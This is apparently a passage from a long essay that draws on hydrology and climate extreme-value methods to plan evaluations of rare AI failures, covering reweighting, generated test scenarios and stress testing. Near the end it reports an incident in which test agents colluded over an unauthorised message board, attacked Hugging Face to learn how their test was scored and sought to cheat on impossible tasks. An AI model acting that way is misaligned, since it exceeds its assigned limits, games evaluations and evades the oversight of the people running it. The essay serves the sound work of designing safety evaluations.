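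A small allowance for heavier rain can greatly change the probability of an extreme. At a gauge where the yearly maximum has a location of 60 mm, a scale of 18 mm and a shape of zero, the 100-year level is 143 mm. If every storm becomes 10% heavier, the yearly chance of exceeding 143 mm rises from 1% to 2%. If every storm becomes 21% heavier, it rises to 4%. The Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall* cites a 2023 analysis by the climate risk group First Street, which found that the likelihood of 100-year rainfall had already increased fourfold in a fifth of the United States.

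### The status of Atlas 15

NOAA's new national rainfall tables, Atlas 15, are designed to use both methods. Volume 1 estimates present rainfall using a covariate. In the Montana pilot, analysts fitted generalized extreme value distributions with global temperature among the inputs, and borrowed data from nearby stations according to distance, elevation and other factors (Smith, 2025, *NOAA Atlas 15 Overview*). The pilot's results differed from those of Atlas 14 by up to 20%, higher in some places and lower in others. For Volume 2, which covers future rainfall, NOAA plans to multiply the Volume 1 estimates by adjustment factors from climate models, which is the allowance method with a separate allowance for each location.

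Reports conflict on whether Volume 2 will appear, mainly because they date from different stages of a political review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the review in spring 2025, and a National Weather Service spokeswoman confirmed to reporters that the work was on hold. Ed Clark, a former director of NOAA's National Water Center, said the research had been almost complete in April. Smith's slides from June 2025 describe a full release with one volume.

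The decision was then reversed, although accounts of the pause differ. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025) reports that the administration halted Volume 2 on July 10 and let it continue barely a week later. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* puts the pause at about a month and reports that NOAA confirmed both volumes were going ahead. Between these two announcements, WUSF (2025) reported that the climate scientist Kenneth Kunkel could not put his team back to work until his university had official confirmation of the funding. In October, Hanrahan (2025), who works on the Atlas at the research institute RTI International, was again presenting methods for both volumes.

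The timetable has slipped since then. NOAA had planned to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states at the beginning of 2026 and final ones later that year. By May, the National Weather Service expected the preliminary estimates by September, and it did not mention Volume 2 in its progress report. NOAA does cover Volume 2 in its questionnaire for reviewers, where it asks which levels of warming, from 1.5°C to 5°C, they would use and how to improve the "proposal to implement" that volume. On September 3, WVXU still described the Atlas as in preparation.

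As of December 2026, Volume 2 is best regarded as planned but without a dependable publication date. Even Volume 1 has little chance of being final this year, because NOAA has promised to hold a 60-day public review and publish answers to the comments. An engineer who needs projections today has to use Atlas 14 with an allowance from another source, and should state which allowance was used.

The warming levels in the questionnaire separate how rainfall responds to warming from how soon the warming will arrive, so an engineer can revise the timing without recalculating the rainfall response. An AI evaluator can likewise report failure rates for several possible mixes of use, with a separate forecast of when each mix will occur.

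### How AI use is changing

An evaluator needs covariates that are measurable in logs and plausibly connected to failure. These four are reasonable candidates.

| Covariate | What to record | Why failures may change with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task length | Number of actions, or working time without human input | More chances to go wrong, and more work built on an early mistake |
| Tool access | Which tools the system can call, and which actions are irreversible | A wrong answer can become a wrong payment |
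| Number of agents | How many AI agents take part, and who controls them | Agents can pass errors to one another |
| User population | Country, language, occupation, experience with the system | Different requests, and different habits of checking the results |

Published data show large changes in some of these, but in different directions on different services. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of consumer messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, while technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of use to about 5%. But *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reported that programming grew from about 11% to more than half of traffic during 2025 on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. OpenRouter's traffic is measured by text processed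 rather than messages, which gives long coding jobs more weight, but the difference in units cannot explain why one share fell and the other rose. Many programmers had probably moved from chat pages to specialised tools. An evaluator would learn little about the pharmacy assistant's customers from either trend.

Trends can also reverse. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reports classify conversations with its Claude models by whether users delegate a task or work through it with the model. Delegation had risen to 49% of conversations by August 2025, when it was the more common pattern, but fell to 45% by that November. A projection that extended the earlier rise would have been too high.

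The most relevant evidence on rare failures comes from the longest tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches went from under 25 minutes to over 45. A chart of typical use would have shown almost none of this increase. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Supervision could therefore fall as a service's users gain experience, even if the model and the tasks stay the same.

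These data cover a few companies and come mostly from the companies themselves. They include little about the number of agents in a task, which may be the fastest-changing of the four covariates.

### Testing for a shift in logs

AI evaluators have the opposite data problem from hydrologists, with very many conversations but very few months of records. With 200,000 conversations a week, an evaluator can distinguish a 1.0% share of long tasks from a 1.1% share, a difference of about three standard errors. Almost any two weeks will therefore show a statistically significant difference, so it makes more sense to compare the change with the usual variation between weeks and to ask whether it would alter the expected number of failures.

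A broader test can detect changes the evaluator did not think to measure. The evaluator mixes conversations from March and June, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to guess the month, and tests it on the rest. If the mixture has equal numbers from each month, accuracy close to 50% means the classifier found no difference. Higher accuracy shows that something changed, and the evaluator can find out what by reading the conversations the classifier labels most confidently. Often the change is harmless, such as users mentioning a holiday.

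Neither test produces a forecast. If the share of long tasks doubled from 1% to 2% over six months, it would reach 4% a year later with linear growth and 8% with continued doubling. Both curves fit the two observations exactly. Even with two years of logs, the evaluator has only 24 monthly values, several of which fall just after a model or price change. Lins and Cohn's warning about short records applies here too, however many conversations each month contains.

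The causes of change are often easier to identify in AI use than in hydrology. A developer knows when it will add a payment tool or open the service in another country. Waiting for a statistical signal before including such a change would be unwise, because the new use may reach its full size within weeks. Requiring both a cause and a signal suits gradual drift in what users ask. For a planned launch, the cause is enough, and the evaluator can run a limited trial to estimate the size of the change.

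### A system retested after 34 months underground

Evaluators seldom retest an unchanged AI system years later. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) did so once in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, with models that locate a person in a mine. Ore and rock distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently at each point in a tunnel, and a smartphone can record the pattern as someone walks. The researchers trained models to recognise 95 classes in a historic German silver mine, nearly all of them combinations of a place and a walking direction.

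The researchers returned to the mine 34 months after the training campaign. They used a phone that had not been on sale when they collected the training data, and the person carrying it had contributed no training recordings. Only 42 of the original classes were still accessible, so a model could place someone in a part of the mine they could not have reached. The original test did not contain this kind of error, and the researchers tracked how often it happened.

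In 95% of 299 training runs, the model achieved a precision of at least 0.39 for the places that remained. This is 16.5 times what guessing would achieve, but it also shows that a model can keep a substantial part of its ability and still be wrong too often to guide someone out of a mine. The 0.39 figure varied by about 0.08 either way, depending on which of the 42 classes the test included.

Researchers usually test by shuffling all the recordings and setting some aside at random. Platte and colleagues found that this method overstated performance by 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with testing on a different phone, and by 0.41 compared with testing on a different person. Part of the reason was that the recordings were cut into overlapping windows, so nearly identical data ended up in both training and test sets. The random test also failed to predict which ways of preparing the sensor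 data would work best after a change.

Some of the loss over the 34 months came from the test itself. The original markers had been removed, and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks, which blurred the boundaries between places. The phone, the person and the date also changed together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. The rate of decline is almost no use to an evaluator of language models, because it comes from one return visit with two walks around a loop, and a magnetic map of a mine changes much less than a chatbot's users do.

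The method of splitting the data carries over better. An evaluator can set aside the newest month, the newest country or all customers who arrived after a certain date, instead of random conversations, and see how well the older data predict the failures there. The errors in these past projections are a better guide to the next projection's error than a random split is. Platte and colleagues also judge each setup by the weakest 5% of its repeated trainings. For one setup, the average passed their test comfortably but the weakest 5% did more than ten times worse than guessing, so a company that trains its model only once might get one of those weak results.

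### Reweighting the kinds of use on record

If the evaluator knows the future mix of use, or is willing to assume one, *reweighting* turns present test results into a projection. It keeps the failure rate for each kind of use and replaces the old shares of use with the new ones. In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles ordinary chat, short agent tasks and long agent tasks. The last two columns show how many failures each kind contributes per 100,000 total uses.

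| Kind of use | Failures per 100,000 | Share now | Future share | Contribution now | Future contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 2 | 90% | 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Short agent tasks | 20 | 9% | 30% | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Long agent tasks | 400 | 1% | 10% | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 7.6 | 47.2 |

The overall failure rate rises more than sixfold, and long tasks cause 85% of the future failures. If chat stays twice as common as short agent tasks, the overall rate per 100,000 is 8 + 392L, where L is the share of long tasks. A share of 20% would give a rate of 86, and 30% would give 126. An owner can calculate the rate for any forecast of L or, to avoid having to forecast it, choose the largest tolerable rate and cap long tasks at the corresponding share.

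The evaluator can get the same result by weighting each tested case by the future share of its type of use divided by the present share. Each chat then counts as two-thirds of a case, each short task as about 3.3 cases and each long task as ten. The projected rate is imprecise because a random sample of 100,000 present uses contains only 1,000 long tasks and about four long-task failures, each of which counts ten times. The estimate is 47 failures per 100,000 uses, with a standard error of about 20. Four observed failures are consistent with a long-task failure rate anywhere between roughly 110 and 1,020 per 100,000, and that uncertainty alone puts the overall rate between about 18 and 110.

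Testing more long tasks reduces the error. If the evaluator could choose 100,000 cases freely and every case cost the same, the best division would be about 20% chat, 32% short tasks and 48% long tasks, which would cut the standard error from 20 to about 4. In practice, long tasks cost much more to run and grade, so the best affordable sample would contain fewer of them.

Reweighting also assumes that failure rates stay the same within each kind of use, and Anthropic's data on the longest stretches of work give a reason to doubt this. Suppose that a long task now takes 100 actions and that every action has the same independent chance of causing a serious failure. If long tasks grow to 300 actions, their failure rate rises from 400 to about 1,195 per 100,000, and the overall rate rises from 47 to 127, even though the tasks are still labeled "long agent task". The evaluator can divide the category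 more finely or make the failure rate depend directly on length, as hydrologists do with temperature. But a constant chance per action is only a convenient starting assumption. An agent might notice and correct its mistakes, or it might build on them and make later actions more dangerous.

### Conditions without a record or a physical law

Now suppose that customers' own AI agents start to use the assistant and soon account for 5% of use. The record contains no such cases, so the required weight is 5% divided by zero, which is undefined. The other kinds of use shrink to 95% of the total and contribute about 45 failures per 100,000 uses. The new kind could add anywhere from 0 failures, if it never fails, to 5,000, if it always does, so the projected total is between about 45 and 5,045.

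It is better to give the range and show how the total depends on the rate guessed to fill the gap. Using the rate for long agent tasks, which seem the most similar, would add 20 to the total. That may be a reasonable first guess, but nothing in the record supports it, and reporting the total to one decimal place would hide the lack of evidence.

Engineers have a stronger basis for extending rainfall estimates to a climate nobody has recorded. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation comes from thermodynamics, and physicists can test it in a laboratory at temperatures Cincinnati has never had. It limits the plausible answers even where no gauge has data. The Australian ranges show that those limits can still be wide, but a projection of 23–110% more rain is far more informative than one of 45 to 5,045 failures.

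The nearest equivalents in AI are scaling laws, which relate a model's average prediction error in training to its size, its data and the computing power used. Researchers fitted these curves to past training runs, and no deeper principle guarantees that they will continue to hold. They also don't describe rare harmful behaviour or how people use the model. What people ask of an AI system depends on its price, on competing products and on what they have heard it can do, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive a fixed percentage for that.

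Even a modest number of direct observations would help far more than a better curve. If 3,000 realistic trials of the new kind of case produced no failures, its failure rate would be below about 100 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. The most failures it could plausibly add would then fall from 5,000 to about 5. The logs contain no such cases, so the evaluator has to construct them.

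## Building test scenarios that the record does not contain

At the end of June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest reached temperatures that had zero probability under a standard statistical fit. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged the daily maximum temperature over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The previous record on this measure was 34.0°C, and the heatwave reached 39.7°C. The heat killed an estimated 619 people in British Columbia and about 300 in Washington and Oregon. Anyone who used the fit to decide which heatwaves to prepare for would have left this one out.

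### How a fitted curve ruled out a real heatwave

Philip and colleagues fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the hottest day of each year up to 2020, with a location parameter that rose with global temperature. It described those years very well. But its shape parameter ξ was about −0.4, and a negative shape means that the curve has an upper limit:

upper limit = μ − σ/ξ,

where μ is the location and σ the scale. For the climate of 2021, the limit was 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C. The heatwave exceeded it by more than four degrees. Fits of this kind imply an infinite return period, as Fischer (2023) points out in *The record-shattering 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*.

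The limit depends heavily on the shape, which is the hardest parameter to estimate. With a scale of 1.7°C, for example, the limit is 4.25°C above the location when ξ is −0.4, and 8.5°C above it when ξ is −0.2. That difference alone would move the limit from 35.5°C to almost 39.8°C.

Philip and colleagues tried three ways of fitting the curve.

| Data used | Shape ξ | Result for 39.7°C in the climate of 2021 |
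| --- | --- | --- |
| Years up to 2020 | About −0.4 | Impossible |
| Years up to 2020, keeping only curves that allow 39.7°C | About −0.2 | Return period of at least 10,000 years |
| All years, including 2021 | Between −0.5 and 0 | Return period of about 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

They considered none of these fully satisfying and used the last, which treats the heatwave as very bad luck. The alternative is that feedbacks, such as those from dry soil, made it a different kind of event from the earlier heatwaves, in which case the earlier years are of little use for estimating its probability. Bad luck is more plausible than it sounds. The heat covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so the world has roughly 60 areas of that size, and a 1,000-year heatwave should strike one of them about every 15 years.

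Zeder, Sippel and colleagues found in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* that the usual method generally underestimates very high return levels. Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* reports that a method which accounts for the spatial extent of each extreme event could have anticipated 96% of the temperatures recorded, but that analysis came after the heatwave. An upper limit estimated from a record depends on what the record contains, so it is a poor reason to discard a test scenario.

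Engineers and climate scientists have several ways to construct an event that the record lacks, and each has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Method | Starting point | Result | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probable maximum precipitation | A region's largest storms and the moistest air it can have | One depth of rain, with no probability | Assume the worst of every condition the system permits |
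| Storm transposition | A real storm from somewhere else | The same storm over a new river basin | Recreate a failure from another product or model |
| UNSEEN | Thousands of simulated years | Extremes worse than the record, with a rough frequency | Generated environments and automated audits |
| Boosting | One extreme in a simulation | Worse versions of it | Adaptive stress testing |

### Assuming the worst of every ingredient

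*Probable maximum precipitation* is traditionally the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible at a given place, over a given area and duration. Engineers use it for dams and nuclear plants, where they want no failure at all. Analysts collect the largest storms in the region and scale each one up to the moistest air the place could have:

maximized rainfall = observed rainfall × (maximum moisture ÷ moisture during the storm).

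Hydrologists estimate extreme rainfall by scaling up recorded storms in proportion to the most water vapour the air could hold. If a storm dropped 300 mm of rain when the air held enough vapour to make a 50 mm layer of water, and the air there could hold at most 65 mm, the maximized rainfall is 390 mm. They then move the storms to the river basin in question and draw a curve above all the results.

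This scales up the moisture but not the storm's efficiency at turning moisture into rain, so the method relies on the record including at least one highly efficient storm. The maximum moisture also comes from past observations, but one degree of warming would raise the 390 mm to about 417 mm. In a 2024 report, *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*, the US National Academies criticised the method for assuming a maximum that no storm can exceed, and for giving estimates without a probability or an allowance for climate change. They recommended redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth with an extremely low yearly chance of being exceeded in a stated climate, and eventually estimating it with high-resolution climate models.

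An AI system's actions can be limited, even though there is no physical maximum for what users may ask it. Suppose the pharmacy assistant can order at most 30 tablets per customer and place at most 500 orders a day without a pharmacist's approval. It could then wrongly order at most 15,000 tablets in a day, whatever users type. An evaluator can calculate this maximum without knowing how likely any conversation is.

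The calculation is only as reliable as the software that enforces the limits, so the evaluator should also test the limits against a model trying to get around them. One way is to instruct or train a copy of the model to cause harm and see whether the safeguards stop it. Mathematicians can prove bounds on how some small neural networks respond to small changes in their input, but these proofs do not extend to a large model that holds open-ended conversations and uses tools.

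Combining the worst value of every variable can also produce a scenario so extreme that no affordable system would pass. The National Academies' objection applies here too, because an owner who sees only the maximum cannot tell whether it is a one-in-a-million event or impossible.

### Moving a failure to a new place

A river basin may have no great storm on record only by chance. In *storm transposition*, a hydrologist takes a severe storm from a similar region, places its rainfall pattern over the basin, adjusts it for local moisture and terrain, and calculates the flood. Repeating this thousands of times with randomly chosen storms and positions also gives the probability of such a flood, based on how often such storms occur across the wider region.

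The weak point is deciding how far a storm may be moved. Southern Colorado's San Luis Valley gets only 7 to 9 inches of precipitation a year because the San Juan Mountains intercept the moisture. *One of the most extreme rainstorms in state records* (Schumacher, 2026) describes an October 2026 storm that dropped 2 to 4 inches there in four days. Several stations with at least a century of data recorded their wettest two days. Up to 8 inches fell high in the surrounding mountains. A hydrologist relying on the valley's own century of data would have predicted too little rain, but would have predicted far too much by moving the mountain rainfall into the valley unchanged.

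To turn an AI failure in one setting into a test for another, an evaluator needs to know what caused it. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes live data because it mistakes them for practice data. A pharmacy assistant could make the same mistake, for example by cancelling a real prescription that looks like a training exercise. The evaluator can build a test of that case, whereas replaying the coding transcript to the pharmacy assistant would be pointless. The evaluator can also leave out any cause that has no equivalent in the pharmacy.

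Public accounts of AI failures often lack the facts an evaluator needs to judge whether a failure could recur under different conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has proposed a list of what investigators should record, which would supply those facts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list includes the models involved, the conditions, the active safeguards and how the agent's reasoning developed. It also includes whether copies of a model colluded and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs.

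### Searching simulated weather

Weather models can simulate far more years of weather than any gauge has recorded. In the UNSEEN method (unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles), researchers simulate the present climate many times, starting from slightly different conditions. They treat each simulated season as one that could have happened and look for extremes beyond the record. The fraction of simulated seasons with such extremes gives a rough estimate of their probability.

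They first have to check that the simulations resemble real weather where observations exist. Philip and colleagues, who used climate simulations in a similar way, checked each model's seasonal cycle, geographical pattern, and the scale and shape of its yearly maxima against observations. In one group of three models, only one passed. That model supplied 4,090 simulated years, enough to contain about four 1,000-year heatwaves.

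A model can pass these checks and still be wrong about how often the most extreme events occur, because there is no data to check that against. In the climate model CESM2, temperature anomalies as extreme as those of 2021 occur about once in 100,000 years, whereas Philip and colleagues estimated from observations that they occur about once in 1,000 years. The simulation is therefore better evidence that such heat can occur than of how often it will.

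The missing event may also be a combination of familiar ones. Insurers in the Mississippi basin can survive a flood at one site, but several floods in one year may exhaust their reserves. *Attention-Based Stochastic Simulation of Climate-Informed Spatiotemporal Flood Risk for Multisite Insurance Portfolios* (Nayak, Gentine and Lall, 2026) uses more than 90 years of data from 117 river gauges to simulate new sequences of floods that preserve the observed tendency of rivers to flood together.

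AI evaluators can search in a similar way with *generated environments*. The evaluator describes a situation in a few sentences, and a language model simulates the customers, tools and any other agents that the system under test interacts with. In an *automated audit*, a language model also chooses what to try next and a second model grades the results, so the evaluator can run thousands of variations and read the ones with the worst grades.

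The check against ordinary conditions also works well here. Before trusting the severe cases, the evaluator should use the same generator to produce everyday pharmacy conversations and compare them with the logs. If the assistant fails five times as often in the generated conversations as in the real ones, the generator is distorting something, and the evaluator should put little trust in its results for severe cases.

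The failure rate on a generated test set does not directly estimate the failure rate in deployment, because the evaluator chose how often each situation occurs. The generator may also share the tested system's blind spots, especially if the two are related models. A climate model computes storms from equations that also govern real air, but a language model playing a customer imitates text about customers, so it is likely to leave out behaviour that people seldom write about.

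### Restarting just before the extreme

Simulating thousands of years to find a few extremes wastes most of the computation. *Boosting* instead starts from an extreme that a simulation has already produced. Researchers go back some days before its peak, make tiny changes to the state of the atmosphere, and rerun the model many times. Small differences grow quickly in weather, so some reruns produce a more severe extreme than the original. Reruns that start too late hardly differ from one another, and most of those that start too early lose the extreme.

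Researchers can use boosting to estimate a probability if they also know how often the starting situation occurs. If it occurs once every 50 years on average and 2% of the reruns break the record, it leads to a record-breaking event once every 2,500 years on average. Such events are more frequent overall if other situations can also lead to them.

Researchers can calculate which changes make an outcome worse instead of making changes at random. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did this in *Gray Swan Factory* with a weather model that lets them trace an outcome back to its starting conditions. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. After small changes to its starting conditions, the simulated storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) starts with a disaster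 and uses an AI model to generate 1,000 different 66-hour weather sequences that lead to it. Some of these sequences may not be physically realistic.

*Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers developed for aircraft collision avoidance, adds a probability to each step of such a search. A program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as another pilot's manoeuvres, and learns to cause a failure using the likeliest disturbances it can find. Among all the paths that end in failure, it looks for the highest value of

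path score = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k,

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the successive disturbances. While it has not yet caused a failure, the program gets partial credit for coming close, for example by reducing the distance between two aircraft.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant can be led to order a dangerous dose in two ways. The first is a single strange request that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The second is a combination of three ordinary events in one conversation: the customer switches to a parent's account (1 in 20), gives a dose in different units (1 in 25) and corrects an earlier answer (1 in 10). If these events are independent, the combination occurs once in 5,000 conversations, 20 times as often as the strange request. Their scores, the natural logs of these probabilities, are −8.5 for the combination and −11.5 for the strange request. A tester who looks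 only for strange requests would miss the more likely path.

The main difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Any exact sentence is extremely unlikely, and longer messages are even less likely, so the evaluator should score kinds of moves, such as "switches account", and estimate their frequencies from logs. Logs don't help when the kind of move is new. The most likely path to failure is only one of many, so its probability is lower than the total chance of failure. Partial credit is harder to define for an assistant than for aircraft, although an evaluator can use the probability of eliciting the harmful answer.

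Evaluators can use a simpler version of boosting on AI agents without calculating probabilities. The evaluator finds a task in which an agent nearly did something unacceptable, restores the state saved just before that point, and reruns the task from there hundreds of times with small changes, such as a shorter deadline or a missing tool. The reruns show how close the agent was to failing and which changes affect the outcome.

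### Judging whether a scenario is plausible

An event's size is a poor guide to its plausibility. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai almost twice the heaviest 12-hour rainfall in the region's 1979–2021 data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that the wind and the humidity were both unusual for Dubai but had precedents there. Only their combination, which carried a great deal of moisture north, was new. Similarly, Philip and colleagues judged that the circulation pattern of the 2021 heatwave was probably not exceptional, although the temperatures were.

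An evaluator can list the conditions a scenario needs and look for a precedent for each one, in this product or another. If every condition has a precedent and they can all occur together, the scenario is plausible even if nobody has seen the combination. If a condition has no precedent, the evaluator should state what would have to change first, such as the addition of a new payment tool, and when that could happen.

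The details of a scenario must also be consistent with each other. In a real cyclone, stronger winds go with lower pressure at the centre, so a simulated storm with violent winds and nearly normal pressure is suspect. An invented customer who has placed orders for ten years but has no prescription history is also suspect, and a model that detects the inconsistency may treat the whole case as a test.

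Scenarios also need to differ from the cases the system has already encountered. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, an AI storm generator, and checks 6,000 of its storms for realism and duplication. A storm counts as useful if it resembles observed storms without copying any in the training data.

It helps to pair each severe scenario with a milder version that has a different correct response. Otherwise, an assistant that refuses every question about doses would pass every dangerous-dose test. Forecasters have the same problem with models that predict extremes too often, so *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for weather models, includes marginal events as well as severe ones.

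Finally, people who did not write the scenario should look for reasons it could not happen. For the pharmacy, these might be a pharmacist and an engineer who knows the ordering software. If they find none, the scenario belongs in the tests even if no one has estimated its probability, though how many tests to give it is a separate decision.

### How AI weather models perform beyond their record

Weather forecasting provides the best direct measurements of how AI performs under conditions missing from its training data, because researchers know what the models trained on and can measure the weather that followed.

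In the cleanest experiment, reported in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed severe storms from the training data of an AI model, FourCastNet. They trained 25 copies of it on five versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. One version left out every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. Another kept the strong storms and left out the same number of other samples at random. The researchers then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

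Models trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though they underestimated their strength somewhat. Models trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa, while real Category 5 storms in this data set fall below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. They did as well as the others on ordinary weather and weaker storms, so tests on ordinary cases would not have revealed the problem.

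The gap was smaller when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean. Models trained without strong Atlantic storms still had some skill on Atlantic Category 5 storms, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in the Pacific. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were just as low, probably because they work by a different mechanism. This supports using one AI product's failures to build tests for another only when the failures would have the same cause in both.

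The Dubai storm may be another example. Five days ahead, the AI model GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm of rain. The reference data show 60 mm, and the previous local maximum was 33 mm. Sun and colleagues found many storms of the same type elsewhere in GraphCast's training data with as much rain or more. Another model, FuXi, was trained on similar data but forecast less than 33 mm. GraphCast may have learned from the storms elsewhere, but this is unproven because the researchers did not retrain it without them.

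The first results across many events favored physics-based forecasting over AI. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, the leading physics-based forecast. They defined records separately for each place and calendar month, which gave 162,751 heat records in 2020 and tens of thousands of cold and wind records. Most of the AI models were more accurate in general, but HRES was more accurate on records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

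Later papers dispute the comparison. Each AI model in it gives a single forecast, trained to be close to the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 40°C and a 90% chance of 34°C, the correct average is 34.6°C. If the temperature reaches 40°C, that forecast looks 5.4 degrees too low, although nothing was wrong with it. *Beyond the record* (2026) makes this objection to testing only on events that turned out to be extreme. HRES avoids this problem because it is a single simulated outcome, not an average. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection by also selecting cases based on whether the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record, and HRES still did better. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) judged the models by how accurate their forecasts could potentially be, and by that measure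 GraphCast beat HRES on record-breaking events for every variable and forecast length.

The more direct answer is to test models that forecast many possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) uses heat records from 2022 to compare two AI systems with IFS, a physics-based set of 50 forecasts from the European centre that also produces HRES.

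| Forecast system | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Records observed for each one expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFS (physics) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The AI systems missed far fewer records than uncorrected IFS. The corrected IFS also missed few, but only by forecasting about 39% more records than occurred. This overforecasting is equivalent to the assistant that refuses everything, and the miss rate alone would not have shown it.

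The AI systems' advantage depends partly on which data their forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues used the starting state of HRES as their reference, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, another standard reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 records appeared in both. Judged against ERA5, the AI systems were no longer consistently better. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured them, but by a smaller margin. Of the station records, 50–52% were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for IFS.

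A model can improve forecasts of one aspect of an extreme event without improving forecasts of another. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI systems on 178 tropical cyclones. For the 2025 storms, WeatherNext 2 (which they call FGN) forecast location better than IFS in about 90% of cases. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and IFS was closer. An emergency planner who chose a system by its location score would know better where to evacuate but might underestimate the damage.

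These results conflict less than they seem to. A heat record in one town may resemble hotter days from other towns in the model's training data. The Category 5 storms in the FourCastNet experiment resembled nothing in the training data from any ocean. Good results on local records are therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a kind of event that is new everywhere, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating to such events.

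StormGen's developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows in their data, including Hurricane Harvey, from training and then tested on them. Developers of language models could likewise withhold a whole class of severe cases, such as every case with more than one agent, from safety training and then test on it.

### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began to work together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that this was outside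 their assigned tasks.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the group, which helped the group do things that no agent could have done alone. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, and knew that a small part of the activity was missing. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the agents clearly cooperated.

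An evaluation that runs one agent at a time cannot reproduce interaction between agents, however often it is repeated. Suppose one agent in 5,000 tries to contact others, and 5% of the rest join once a channel exists. In 1,000 separate tests, there is an 18% chance of seeing even one attempt, and no other agent would be present to join. With 20,000 agents running at once, there is a 98% chance of at least one attempt, after which about 1,000 agents would join. Multiplying the single-agent rate by 20,000 would predict only four agents involved.

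The scenario combined ordinary conditions: many agents running at once, some impossible tasks and a strong drive to get a passing score. An evaluator could have invented it by listing the assumptions that the agents' safety depended on, including their isolation, and testing what would happen if each one were false. An evaluator could also have found it by taking a run in which an agent had noticed signs of the others and restarting it with more agents.

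The pharmacy chain faces a version of this problem once customers send their own agents, because agents belonging to different customers might share a wording that gets orders approved. The evaluator can build a test pharmacy and run 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 customer agents against the same assistant, with some of them asking for orders it should refuse. If the agents do not affect one another, the failure rate per agent should stay about the same. If it rises, the chain has a reason to limit how many agents can connect at once. A flat rate up to 1,000 agents is reassuring for a service of about that size, but at a rate of one attempt per 5,000 agents, about four out of five such tests would end without any agent trying to contact the others.

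## When users, attackers or the system itself change the conditions

A dike doesn't change the storms it must withstand, so hydrologists can estimate the load from past records before designing it. The main limit of the comparison with engineering is that some conditions of AI use change in response to the system or the test itself. An evaluator can have an accurate record and fit the tail of the distribution well, and still be wrong because people or the model behave differently once the system is in use.

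### The levee effect

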